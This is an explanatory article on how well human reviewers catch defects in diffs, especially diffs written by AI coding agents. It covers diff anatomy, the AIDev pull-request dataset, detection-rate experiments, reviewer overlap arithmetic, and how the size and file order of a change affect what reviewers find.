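# Diff-only code review of AI-generated changes and what reviewers miss

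## What does a reviewer see in a diff?

In code review, developers check each other's changes to a program before merging them. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) surveys 139 papers on the form of review that most projects use today. Reviewers use software tools to examine small changes when they have time, without holding a meeting. They look for defects and possible improvements without running the software.

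A reviewer usually reads a diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. Reviewers have worked this way for decades, assuming that another person wrote the change and understood it. AI systems now write a good deal of the code they review, and the reviewer may be the first person to look at it.

### The parts of a diff

Suppose an online shop has a function that works out what a customer owes after using a coupon. A developer notices that a coupon worth more than the basket gives a total below zero, and proposes this invented change:

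```
--- a/shop/cart.py
+++ b/shop/cart.py
@@ -41,8 +41,9 @@ def order_total(items, coupon):
     subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
     if coupon is None:
         return subtotal
-    total = subtotal - coupon.amount
-    return total
+    discount = min(coupon.amount, subtotal)
+    total = subtotal - discount
+    return round(total, 2)
 
 
 def shipping_cost(order):
```

The first two lines give the name of the file before and after the change. The line with the @ signs starts a hunk, which is one continuous stretch of altered code. Here, eight lines starting at line 41 of the old file have become nine lines starting at line 41 of the new one. Git, the program most projects use to track versions, also prints the name of the function the hunk belongs to. Below that, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one. An edited line appears as a removal followed by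 an addition. In this diff, the old code subtracted the coupon's full value. The new code subtracts the coupon or the subtotal, whichever is smaller, and rounds the result to two decimal places.

The lines without a sign are context. Git's *diff context options* and GNU's *Unified Format*, the manual page for the layout above, both give three lines on either side as the default. The GNU page adds that patch, the program that applies a diff to a file, typically needs at least three lines of context to work properly. That is enough to find the right place in a file, but judging whether the change is right is harder. In the example, the three lines below the change are two blank lines and the start of an unrelated function.

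The diff comes with a description, which for this change might read: "Prevent negative totals. A coupon larger than the basket took the total below zero, so cap the discount at the subtotal." A careful reader will notice that the description leaves out the rounding, and may ask about it. Neither the description nor the diff shows whether code in another file relied on negative totals, for example to issue store credit.

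The reviewer also sees the results of continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on each proposed change. GitHub shows each check as pending, passing or failing. A pass doesn't guarantee that the check ran. According to GitHub's *About status checks*, a skipped job still reports "Success", and anyone with write access to the repository can set the state of any check. Even a real pass covers only the tests that exist, so if the shop has no test with an oversized coupon, the old code passed too.

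### From submission to merge

Davila and Nunes divide the review of a change into two phases. In the first, the author packages the changed code with a description, and a person or tool picks suitable reviewers and notifies them. In the second, each reviewer checks the code, discusses it with the author and the other reviewers, and decides whether to accept it, reject it or ask for rework. If a reviewer asks for rework, the revised change goes through the process again.

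On GitHub the package is a pull request. The developers of the Linux kernel do the same thing by email: the author sends a patch to a mailing list and reviewers reply to it. Anyone who can read a GitHub repository may review a pull request there, and a project can list the owners of particular files, from whom the site then requests a review automatically. A reviewer who submits a review has to choose one of three outcomes, which GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines as follows:

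- "Approve" signals that the changes are ready to merge, that is, to become part of the project's code.
- "Request changes" flags problems that the author should address first.
- "Comment" leaves general feedback and takes neither position.

None of the three merges the pull request. Merging is a separate step, and a project's administrators can require one or more approvals, passing checks, or both before it. If they require neither, someone can merge a pull request without any review.

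### Diff-only review as one end of a range

In a diff-only review, the reviewer decides by reading the diff and its description, without running the code or studying the unchanged code that the change affects. Someone who reads the coupon change, sees that CI passed and approves it has done a diff-only review, because they didn't run the code themselves.

The same reviewer could look beyond the diff. Opening the rest of the file would take a minute. Searching the project for every call to the function would take longer, as would starting the shop and paying for a 30-dollar basket with a 50-dollar coupon. The reviewer could also ask the author why the total needs rounding. GitHub's *Giving reviews* describes thorough reviews as ones that "go beyond reading the diff top to bottom", and its *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* explains how to open a change in an online workspace and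 run it there. Under the definition that Davila and Nunes use, however, running the software is not code review. Diff-only review is therefore close to what researchers have traditionally meant by code review, and a reviewer who stops there is not necessarily being careless.

It is hard to find out how often reviewers stop there, because repositories record decisions but hardly any of the work behind them. If two people approve the coupon change without comment, one after an hour of trying out coupons and the other after twenty seconds, each leaves only a name, a verdict and a time. The change's author cannot tell the two reviews apart either. GitHub's *How to review code effectively* (2023), an engineer's guide on the company's blog, warns that a blanket approval can leave the author wondering whether the review was thorough.

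Researchers therefore rely on weak, indirect signs, mainly the number of comments and the delay before a review. A comment about a distant file suggests that the reviewer opened it, but the lack of one doesn't show whether they did. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from when a pull request was opened to when a review was submitted. The median rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 in the later half. Yu, Jia and colleagues think longer waits in a queue are a more likely explanation than more careful review, but their data include no measure of reading time that could settle the matter.

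### Coding agents and how much code they write

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a code repository and submits changes with limited human direction. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) distinguishes agents from two earlier kinds of tool. Autocomplete proposes the next few words or lines while a developer types. Chat-style assistants write a function or file on request, and the developer decides where it goes. An agent takes on a whole task, which includes reading the code, planning a change, running tools and tests, and opening a pull request. Some agents also respond to review. In an example from a later paper by the same three researchers, a maintainer assigns an issue to GitHub Copilot, the agent submits a patch with a detailed description, a human reviewer objects, and the agent pushes a correction and replies.

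Nobody has measured how much of the world's new code comes from such systems. The best-known figures come from companies that sell them. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the result. By October he was calling that number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He preferred to cite output instead. In the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest AI system, engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports these figures but cautions that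 they do not establish how much of the improvement is due to AI.

Anthropic reports a higher number, stating in the filing for its stock-market listing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* also reports from the filing that the average daily volume of code per engineer over the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times that of 2024. Both figures come from internal systems. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code reaches production without human editing, and that it concedes no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

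Taken at face value, the second figure matters more for review than the first. If Anthropic's engineers read everything, each would have about 45 times as much to read as in 2024. They presumably don't read it all, since the company also uses Claude to review code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the product's codebase. A reviewer without such a model cannot fill in from memory what a diff leaves out.

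The share is probably lower outside the AI companies. According to EconoTimes, 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure relies on their own guesses, and "significantly assisted" covers far more than the work of agents.

### The AIDev dataset

Most of what researchers know about how people review agents' work comes from AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan built at Queen's University in Canada. The first release, in July 2025, held 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the current release, which holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories and stops at 1 August 2025. For most questions about review, the useful part is a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests, because only this subset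 includes review verdicts, comments, diffs and a timeline of events. It draws on 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity).

The table below combines the search terms and start dates from the first release with the counts from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which also describes how developers use each agent.

| Agent | How it gets its tasks | Sign that identifies its pull requests | Collection starts | Pull requests in the subset |
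|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Developer calls it directly | Branch name starting with "codex/" | 16 May 2025 | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | Maintainer assigns it an issue | Branch name starting with "copilot/", and the account name | 1 January 2025 | 4,970 |
| Devin | Slack or a web page | Devin's own bot account | 24 December 2024 | 4,827 |
| Cursor | Developer calls it directly | Branch name starting with "cursor/" | 1 January 2025 | 1,541 |
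| Claude Code | Developer calls it directly | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 | 459 |

Codex accounts for 65% of the subset, and its data covers only the eleven weeks after its release. Unless the researchers separate the agents, an average over "AI agents" in AIDev therefore mostly reflects Codex during those weeks. Claude Code, at just over 1%, barely affects the average.

AIDev identifies agent-written changes by the signs in the third column, so it misses a change if the developer submits it from an ordinary branch and doesn't mention the agent. Such a change could be among the roughly 6,600 human pull requests that researchers use for comparison. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates that set to January to June 2025, when many developers already had AI assistants.

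The subset also mixes very different kinds of work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 14,450 pull requests that add features, 8,106 that fix bugs and 3,887 that change documentation, which is unlikely to make a program misbehave. An automatic classifier assigned these labels.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) takes its pull requests from AIDev, whose data ends more than a year earlier, and its findings do not extend to private or legacy code. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) limit their findings to open-source projects and to the agent versions in the dataset, because agents keep changing.

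Coding agents have changed a good deal since the summer of 2025. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that August. AIDev's curated subset has 459 pull requests from Claude Code over five months. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes per change, or they may take on larger changes in which mistakes are harder to spot, and reviewers' habits may have changed too. A rate from the summer of 2025 could therefore be too high or too low for the agents of late 2026, and AIDev has no later pull requests to check it against.

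## How many defects do human reviewers find?

Published figures vary widely. In one experiment, about a fifth of reviewers noticed a missing check on a number, while inspection teams in the 1970s found more than four-fifths of the known errors in a program. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers measured and which defects they counted.

### Measuring the detection rate

The detection rate is the share of the defects present in a change that review finds:

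detection rate = defects found in review ÷ defects present before review

If a change contains ten defects and its reviewers report four, the detection rate is 40%. The other six become escaped defects once someone merges the change.

Counting the defects that reviewers report is fairly easy, but counting the ones they miss requires knowing every defect in the code. Experimenters get round this by planting defects themselves. In the earlier coupon change, an experimenter could replace `min` with `max`, which makes an order free whenever the coupon is worth less than the basket, and show the diff to 50 developers. If 30 of them report the fault, the detection rate for that planted defect is 60%.

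The detection rate in an experiment with planted defects depends on which defects the experimenter plants. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs for an experiment with 29 developers. They left out faults that are very easy to spot, such as crashes, because they doubted that developers would realistically submit code with such faults for review. The developers would presumably have found a larger share of the issues if crashes had been included. Most of the 48 were maintainability issues, such as duplicated code, so a rate for the whole set would be a poor measure of how well reviewers find bugs. The developers also reported some problems that nobody had planted, so even an experimenter's count of the defects present can be too low.

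Nobody has a complete count of the defects in a real project. Researchers can wait for bug reports, but some defects take years to surface and others never do. If the coupon change stops the shop from issuing store credit and no customer complains, researchers won't count the defect.

Even the number of defects reviewers find is uncertain from project records. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, Beller and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 changes that developers made to code under review in two projects. 10% to 22% of these changes did not follow from any explicit comment, and developers discarded 7% to 35% of the review comments. Some of the uncommented changes may have fixed bugs that developers spotted while rereading their own diffs, and some of the discarded comments may have been right.

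### Fagan's inspections

The highest of the well-known rates comes from IBM. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan (1976) defined "error detection efficiency", his term for the detection rate, as the errors an inspection finds divided by all the errors in the product before the inspection. He used it to estimate how many errors remained. For example, if inspections usually find 50% of errors and one finds ten in a module, about ten more probably remain.

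An inspection was a formal procedure, usually carried out by a team of four: a moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who coded it and a tester. Each first studied the material alone, using checklists of common errors. They then met for no more than two hours at a time, because most teams found fewer errors after that. One member paraphrased the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the team looked for errors. They noted each error without trying to solve it. Afterwards the author fixed the errors and the moderator checked that every one had been resolved. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again. For operating-system code, Fagan suggested planning for about 150 lines per hour of meeting.

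Fagan's best figure, 82%, comes from one program of 4,439 statements that two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote in COBOL in 1975. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing then found eight more per thousand, and none appeared in the first six months of use, so the inspections had caught 38 of every 46 known errors. The true rate may have been lower, because the total leaves out any errors still unnoticed by then. In a case from systems programming, design and code inspections together found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. Fagan cautioned that IBM's results depended on many factors and were not representative of every situation.

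His inspectors also worked through whole modules using checklists, advantages that today's reviewer lacks. About half of the errors they found at Aetna were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. A diff doesn't show a check that nobody wrote, so a reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

### Experiments on missed vulnerabilities

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) came much closer to diff-only review. They recruited developers online and showed each a change of about 140 lines of Java in a side-by-side diff modelled on Gerrit, a popular review tool. The change, a feature for managing employees' vacations, belonged to no existing project, so nobody already knew the code. The changed lines contained everything a reviewer needed to find the fault. The invitation described a study of code review without mentioning security.

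Each developer reviewed a change containing one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by a failure to check user input. In the first, the program pasted an employee's ID directly into a database query, so someone could change what the database does by typing a fragment of query language instead of an ID. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in many textbooks. In the second, the program accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative one. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the developers that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

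| Vulnerability | Reviewers | Found it unprompted | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |
| Both | 146 | 66 (45%) | 20 | 60 |

Based on the percentages, developers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues describe them as seven times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

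Each change also contained an ordinary bug, a mishandled corner case, included to check that the developers were taking the task seriously. Only 76 of the 146 developers (52%) found it, so the low detection rates are not limited to security defects. Eight of the developers who never found the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

These rates could be too high or too low for everyday work. They may be too high because Braz and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped the review, made no remarks or admitted to not taking it seriously, so the table leaves out people who approve changes after barely looking at them. They may be too low because the volunteers had no product to protect, and people pay more attention when more is at stake.

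The second look helps separate reviewers who could not recognise the fault from those who were looking for something else. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it once they knew there was a vulnerability. One explained, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices". The warning helped reviewers much less with the unchecked number, which 7 of 52 then found. Several of the others said they lacked the knowledge or experience to spot it.

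Developers may not realise how rarely they think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers which issues they focus on during review, and only nine named security, although 105 worked on security-sensitive software. When a later question mentioned security, 111 said they always consider it.

Reviewers also miss vulnerabilities when they are asked for a security review from the start. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and two kinds of attack that work through a user's browser. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Braz and colleagues cite these results as a sign of relatively low effectiveness.

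In the same experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer who flagged every line would score 100%. A high rate means little unless we also know roughly how often the reviewer was wrong.

### Why the rates differ so much

Fagan's 82% is consistent with the 45% in the table because Fagan measured teams that inspected the design and then the code, whereas Braz and colleagues measured one person reading a diff. Four people who each find 35% of the errors would together find 82% of them if their misses were independent (1 − 0.65⁴ = 0.82). Fagan's inspectors may therefore have been no better individually than the developers in the later experiment.

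The mix of defects matters at least as much. The 45% is an average over two groups, one given an easy fault and the other a hard one. With the same reviewers, the overall rate would have been about 65% if everyone had received the SQL injection and about 21% if everyone had received the unchecked number.

Earlier checks also change the mix of defects that reviewers see. Fagan's teams inspected code as soon as it compiled cleanly, before any testing, so they could still find errors that a first run would have exposed. Today the author has often run the code, and CI has tested it, before a reviewer opens the diff. The remaining defects are probably fewer and harder to see, so a reviewer may have a lower detection rate than an inspector in 1976 even though the merged code is better. The size of the change and the order of its files also affect what reviewers find.

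Averaging results across the literature cannot correct for all of this. Wang, Ueda and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Benchmark Code Review Studies?*, examined 112 code review studies published from 2011 to 2019 and counted 457 different metrics. They concluded that researchers could not yet compare the studies against a common benchmark. A rate of 45% or 82% is therefore best read alongside the defects, reviewers and procedure that produced it.

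### What reviewers comment on

Most of the defects that reviewers report have little to do with whether the program works. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, distinguish functional defects from "evolvability defects", which make code harder to understand or modify. They classified 388 defects from nine industry reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews, and found that 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior. Beller and colleagues found the same ratio, about 75 to 25, among the problems that developers fixed during review in open-source projects, although they had expected a different result.

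In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Participants reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than participants expected. According to Wang and colleagues, the study shows that review rarely detects deep or subtle problems.

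The 75:25 split describes the defects reviewers report and doesn't measure how many they miss. If a change contains one bug and three badly named variables, a reviewer who reports all four produces this split and has found every bug. If a change contains ten bugs, a reviewer who reports one of them and three bad names produces the same split but has missed 90% of the bugs. The split also doesn't show that reviewers find few bugs. A quarter of the defects Mäntylä and Lassenius counted is about 190 functional defects in 32 reviews, or roughly six per review.

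Catching bugs is only one purpose of code review. Bacchelli and Bird found that it also spreads knowledge through a team and keeps people aware of each other's work. Mäntylä and Lassenius add that running the software won't reveal a badly structured function, and that finding such problems is most valuable in long-lived products. These benefits are a good reason to keep reviewing code, but they don't help a project that treats approval as evidence that a change works, because a reviewer can improve the names, share what they know and still miss the bug.

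### Review coverage and defects after release

There is some evidence that reviewed code ends up with fewer bugs. Researchers compare parts of a project by review coverage (the proportion of changes that anyone reviewed) and participation (how actively people took part). *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices on Software Quality* (McIntosh et al., 2016) compares both with defects found after release. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) summarises recent research showing that components with a high proportion of reviewed changes tend to need less fixing after release.

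That finding is compatible with a low detection rate. If review catches 45% of defects, a fully reviewed component keeps 55 of every 100, while an unreviewed one keeps all 100. But the comparison doesn't prove that review made the difference, because a team that reviews every change may also test more carefully or assign its best people to the important components. Bavota and Russo considered the link between code review and the introduction of bugs still largely unexplored.

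The evidence on participation is less consistent, at least for security. Braz and colleagues cite several studies in which more reviews and more reviewers were associated with more secure software, and one study of the Chromium browser that contradicts them. Projects may assign extra reviewers to their riskiest changes, which would make them look less useful than they are. The extra reviewers may also miss the same problems as the first.

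### What another reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer finds 40% of the defects in a change, independently of the other reviewers. One reviewer misses 60% of the defects, two together miss 0.6² = 36%, and three miss 0.6³ = 21.6%.

Now suppose that half of the defects are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because the evidence lies in a file outside the diff, and that each reviewer finds 80% of the rest. The average detection rate is still 40% (0.5 × 0.8). Three reviewers together miss all of the invisible defects and 0.8% (0.2³) of the visible ones, so 50.4% of all defects escape (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.008).

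| Reviewers | Escape if all defects are equally hard to find | Escape if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 52% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 50.0% |

The two cases give the same result with one reviewer, so an experiment that reports only the average detection rate of individual reviewers can't distinguish them. A team that used such an experiment's 40% rate to plan for three reviewers would expect to miss about a fifth of the defects, but it could miss half.

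If one reviewer finds a particular defect with probability p, then n reviewers working separately all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected share of defects that escape is the average of this probability over all defects. For two or more reviewers and a given average p, that share is lowest when all defects are equally hard to find, because when difficulty varies, the extra reviewers mostly find the easy defects again.

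The rates from the experiment by Braz and colleagues show how much this can matter even when reviewers have some chance of finding every defect. Suppose half of a project's defects are as easy to find as the SQL injection (65%) and half are as hard as the unchecked number (21%). If the average rate of 43% applied to every defect, three reviewers would miss 18% of them. With the two separate rates, they would miss 4% of the easy defects and 49% of the hard ones, or about 27% overall.

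Both faults in that experiment were plainly visible, so reviewers can miss the same defect even when they have the information needed to find it. This can happen when they share habits, such as checking for good programming practice without asking what happens if a user enters a negative number. A third reviewer with the same habits and the same diff adds little.

Fagan's advice on team size fits this arithmetic. He warned against enlarging a team beyond four for its own sake, but if the program had many connections to other code, he recommended including the programmers of that code. If the third reviewer in the example with invisible defects is one of those programmers, and finds half of the defects the other two cannot see but no others, 27% of all defects escape. That compares with 50.4% for three reviewers who share a blind spot, even though this reviewer alone would find only 25% of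 all defects.

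## How do the size and order of a change affect what reviewers find?

A team can give each reviewer less to read instead of adding reviewers. Guides to code review often recommend reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a time, a range that comes from a 2006 study of one team at Cisco Systems. A company that sells code review software ran the study and counted the defects reviewers found per line, but it didn't know how many they missed.

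### The Cisco study

SmartBear followed the developers of MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing product, for ten months and summarised the work in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* on AgileConnection. Fifty developers on three continents reviewed every change before it entered version control. They used SmartBear's tool, Code Collaborator, which displayed the old and new code side by side and recorded the lines under review, the hours spent and the defects reviewers logged. Developers could check in a change only once every reviewer agreed that no defects remained. According to *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a SmartBear white paper, the rules also banned in-person review meetings. The data cover 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

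SmartBear compared reviews without planting defects or assigning changes of different sizes. It measured "defect density", the number of defects that reviewers logged per 1,000 lines. Density dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines, and was also lower when reviewers read faster. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum, and that nobody should read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Its third limit, an hour per session, follows largely from the other two, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour. SmartBear adds that people generally lose concentration after 60 to 90 minutes of any demanding activity.

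The developers evidently didn't keep to these limits during the study. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each, more than three times the maximum. A few very large reviews may have raised that average.

In the blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley complains that the study reads a bit like a sales pitch because Cisco ends up using SmartBear's product. This is a good reason to be wary of SmartBear's general conclusion that lightweight reviews are "effective and efficient". It matters less for the size limit, because the company had no obvious reason to prefer 200 lines to 600. The choice of measure is a bigger problem there.

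### What defects per line can and cannot show

The density of defects found depends on both the reviewer and the code:

defects found per line = detection rate × defects present per line

Suppose a reviewer finds five of the ten defects in a 200-line change. The detection rate is 50%, and the density is 25 defects found per 1,000 lines. If the reviewer then finds ten of the 20 defects in a 1,000-line change that consists mostly of renamed variables, the detection rate is still 50%, but the density falls to 10 per 1,000 lines. The second review looks much worse on SmartBear's chart, although the reviewer did equally well.

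SmartBear faced this ambiguity in the roughly 15% of reviews where the author had annotated the change beforehand, which turned up barely any defects. The authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author mentioned. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had found the mistakes, because reviewers often argued with the notes and thought about effects elsewhere in the code. It therefore took a low defect density as a sign of good code when authors had annotated the change, and as a sign of poor reviewing when the change was large. Both interpretations may be right, but the density figures alone cannot establish either.

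### How fast reviewers read

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied reading speed with a measure much closer to the detection rate. They used records from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers log their time and every defect they find, including those found later in testing. From these records they estimated the share of defects each review removed. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and found that speed still mattered after controlling for other factors, such as the developer's ability. Code reviews were effective at 200 lines an hour or less, catching more than half of the defects.

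That is half of SmartBear's limit, and Fagan's 150 lines per hour of meeting is even lower. The developers whose records Kemerer and Paulk used were reviewing their own programs. Someone who has never seen the code may need to read more slowly to find as much.

### Which file comes first

GitHub and Gerrit list the files in a change alphabetically, so a file's name usually determines when the reviewer gets to it. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether this order affects what reviewers find. They asked developers to review a change of five Java files, each about 50 lines long, and planted a defect in each of two files. One of these files came first and the other last, and for about half of the developers they swapped the two by renaming them. They analysed results from 106 people, leaving out anyone who didn't finish, or who made no remarks and spent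 less than ten minutes on the review.

One defect was a corner case. The documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code checked for a level above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other was a missing `break` statement in a list of shipping rates. Without it, the program set the UK rate and then ran the next instruction, which doubled the cost.

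| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner case when it was in the last file. The detection rate fell by 25 percentage points, or about two-fifths. The smaller difference for the missing `break` could easily be due to chance.

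Reviewers can spot a missing `break` as a familiar pattern without understanding what the code is for. To find the corner case, they have to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice that the two disagree. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this extra effort explains why being last made only the corner case harder to find, but they did not test this explanation.

On average, the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, even though the whole change was only about 250 lines long, well within SmartBear's maximum. Following the advice on size therefore doesn't ensure that the last file gets as much attention as the first. Most of the developers were unaware of any effect; when asked afterwards about the corner case, 73% said its position had made no difference to whether they found it.

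Reviewers on real projects also comment less on files shown later. Fregnan and colleagues found this in pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and for test files, which attract fewer comments and tend to come late in alphabetical order. But fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers missed more defects.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for escaped defects in 330,343 merged pull requests. They counted a file as having one if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix to it, which they identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the developers' notes. The share of files with an escaped defect rose from 56.7% for the first file in a pull request to 61.5% for the thirtieth. This is weak evidence that order matters. The measure marks more than half of all files as defective,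 so it probably counts a lot of ordinary maintenance, and a fix may concern a fault that was years old. Some of the increase may also come from size, because only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file.

### Defects spread over several files

The order of files may matter most when a reviewer has to combine information from different places. Suppose a change makes a shop's `order_total` function return cents instead of dollars. Ten files later, the same change adds code that prints the total on a receipt with a dollar sign. Each file looks fine on its own, so a reviewer will notice the problem only if they remember the first file when they reach the receipt.

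Researchers call such defects delocalised. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) ran an experiment on how developers' review performance relates to working memory, the limited store people use to keep facts in mind during a task. According to a summary by Fregnan and colleagues, working memory capacity was associated with finding delocalised defects but only weakly with finding other kinds.

Baum and his co-authors propose ordering a change so that related code, such as a function and the calls to it, appears together. In the example, the receipt would come right after `order_total`, so the reviewer would have less to remember. But some group of files still has to come last, and the proposal doesn't determine which.

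Reviewers can also choose their own order. Rahman and colleagues cite a finding by Bouraffa and colleagues that 44.6% of reviewers did not follow alphabetical order, often starting with the largest diffs or with files connected to the description. This may reduce the influence of file names, but some files will still be reviewed last.

### Splitting a change into parts

Developers often advise each other to submit unrelated changes separately. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this advice with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The participants first added three features to a Java game of about 3,000 lines to become familiar with it. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes across seven files, which added a new behaviour for one of the game's enemies and reorganised existing code. The changes contained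 three planted defects. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and half received the new behaviour and the reorganisation in separate pull requests.

| Result | One pull request (14 people) | Two pull requests (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

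Splitting the change did not help people find more defects, finish sooner or understand its purpose better. It did reduce false alarms, which was the only statistically significant difference in the table. Screen recordings showed that people with two pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in, while those with one tended to judge it from the diff, which may explain the reduction. A single pull request may therefore have encouraged diff-only review.

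The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on detection. It also provides little evidence about splitting a 1,000-line change, because 100 lines is already below every recommended limit. di Biase and colleagues caution that larger or more complex changes might give different results.

Overall, the 28 participants caught planted defects in 37 of 84 chances (44%) while reviewing roughly 430 lines an hour, which is within SmartBear's upper limit. Only one participant found the hardest defect. Defects can be very hard to spot even in small changes. The patches in the "hypocrite commits" experiment on Linux were only a few lines long.

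### Why reviewers may find less in larger changes

di Biase and colleagues also cite the experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli as evidence that reviewers perform significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones. There are several possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Fatigue is the most familiar explanation. If reviewers find less because they are tired, taking a break or returning to the change the next day should help. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues fits this explanation only loosely, because a review of 250 lines probably took less than an hour, and the developers may instead have spent too little time on the last file.

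Time pressure would produce the same pattern even in reviewers who aren't tired. A reviewer who spends an hour on every change reads a 200-line change at 200 lines an hour and a 1,200-line change at 1,200 lines an hour. SmartBear expects reviewers to find about 15 defects an hour. If this reviewer finds 15 in each change, the defect density falls from 75 to 12.5 per 1,000 lines. Splitting the larger change into six parts would help only if the reviewer then spent an hour on each. SmartBear explains its own chart similarly, saying that a reviewer doesn't want to spend weeks on a review, so she does a worse job on each file.

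Larger changes may also be harder to review because their parts can interact. Five files form 10 pairs and twenty files form 190. Most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer has to find out which ones interact. Splitting a change can make defects caused by these interactions harder to find. If the new `order_total` and the receipt are in separate pull requests, neither diff contains both parts of the defect.

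The effect may partly come from how researchers count defects. Large changes often include renamed variables, moved files and generated code, which probably contain fewer defects per line.

The Cisco data can't separate these explanations, because the developers chose both the size of their changes and the time they spent reviewing. The experiments by Fregnan et al. and di Biase et al. each used changes of a single overall size. An experiment could separate the explanations by planting the same defects in small and large changes and controlling the time reviewers spend per line.

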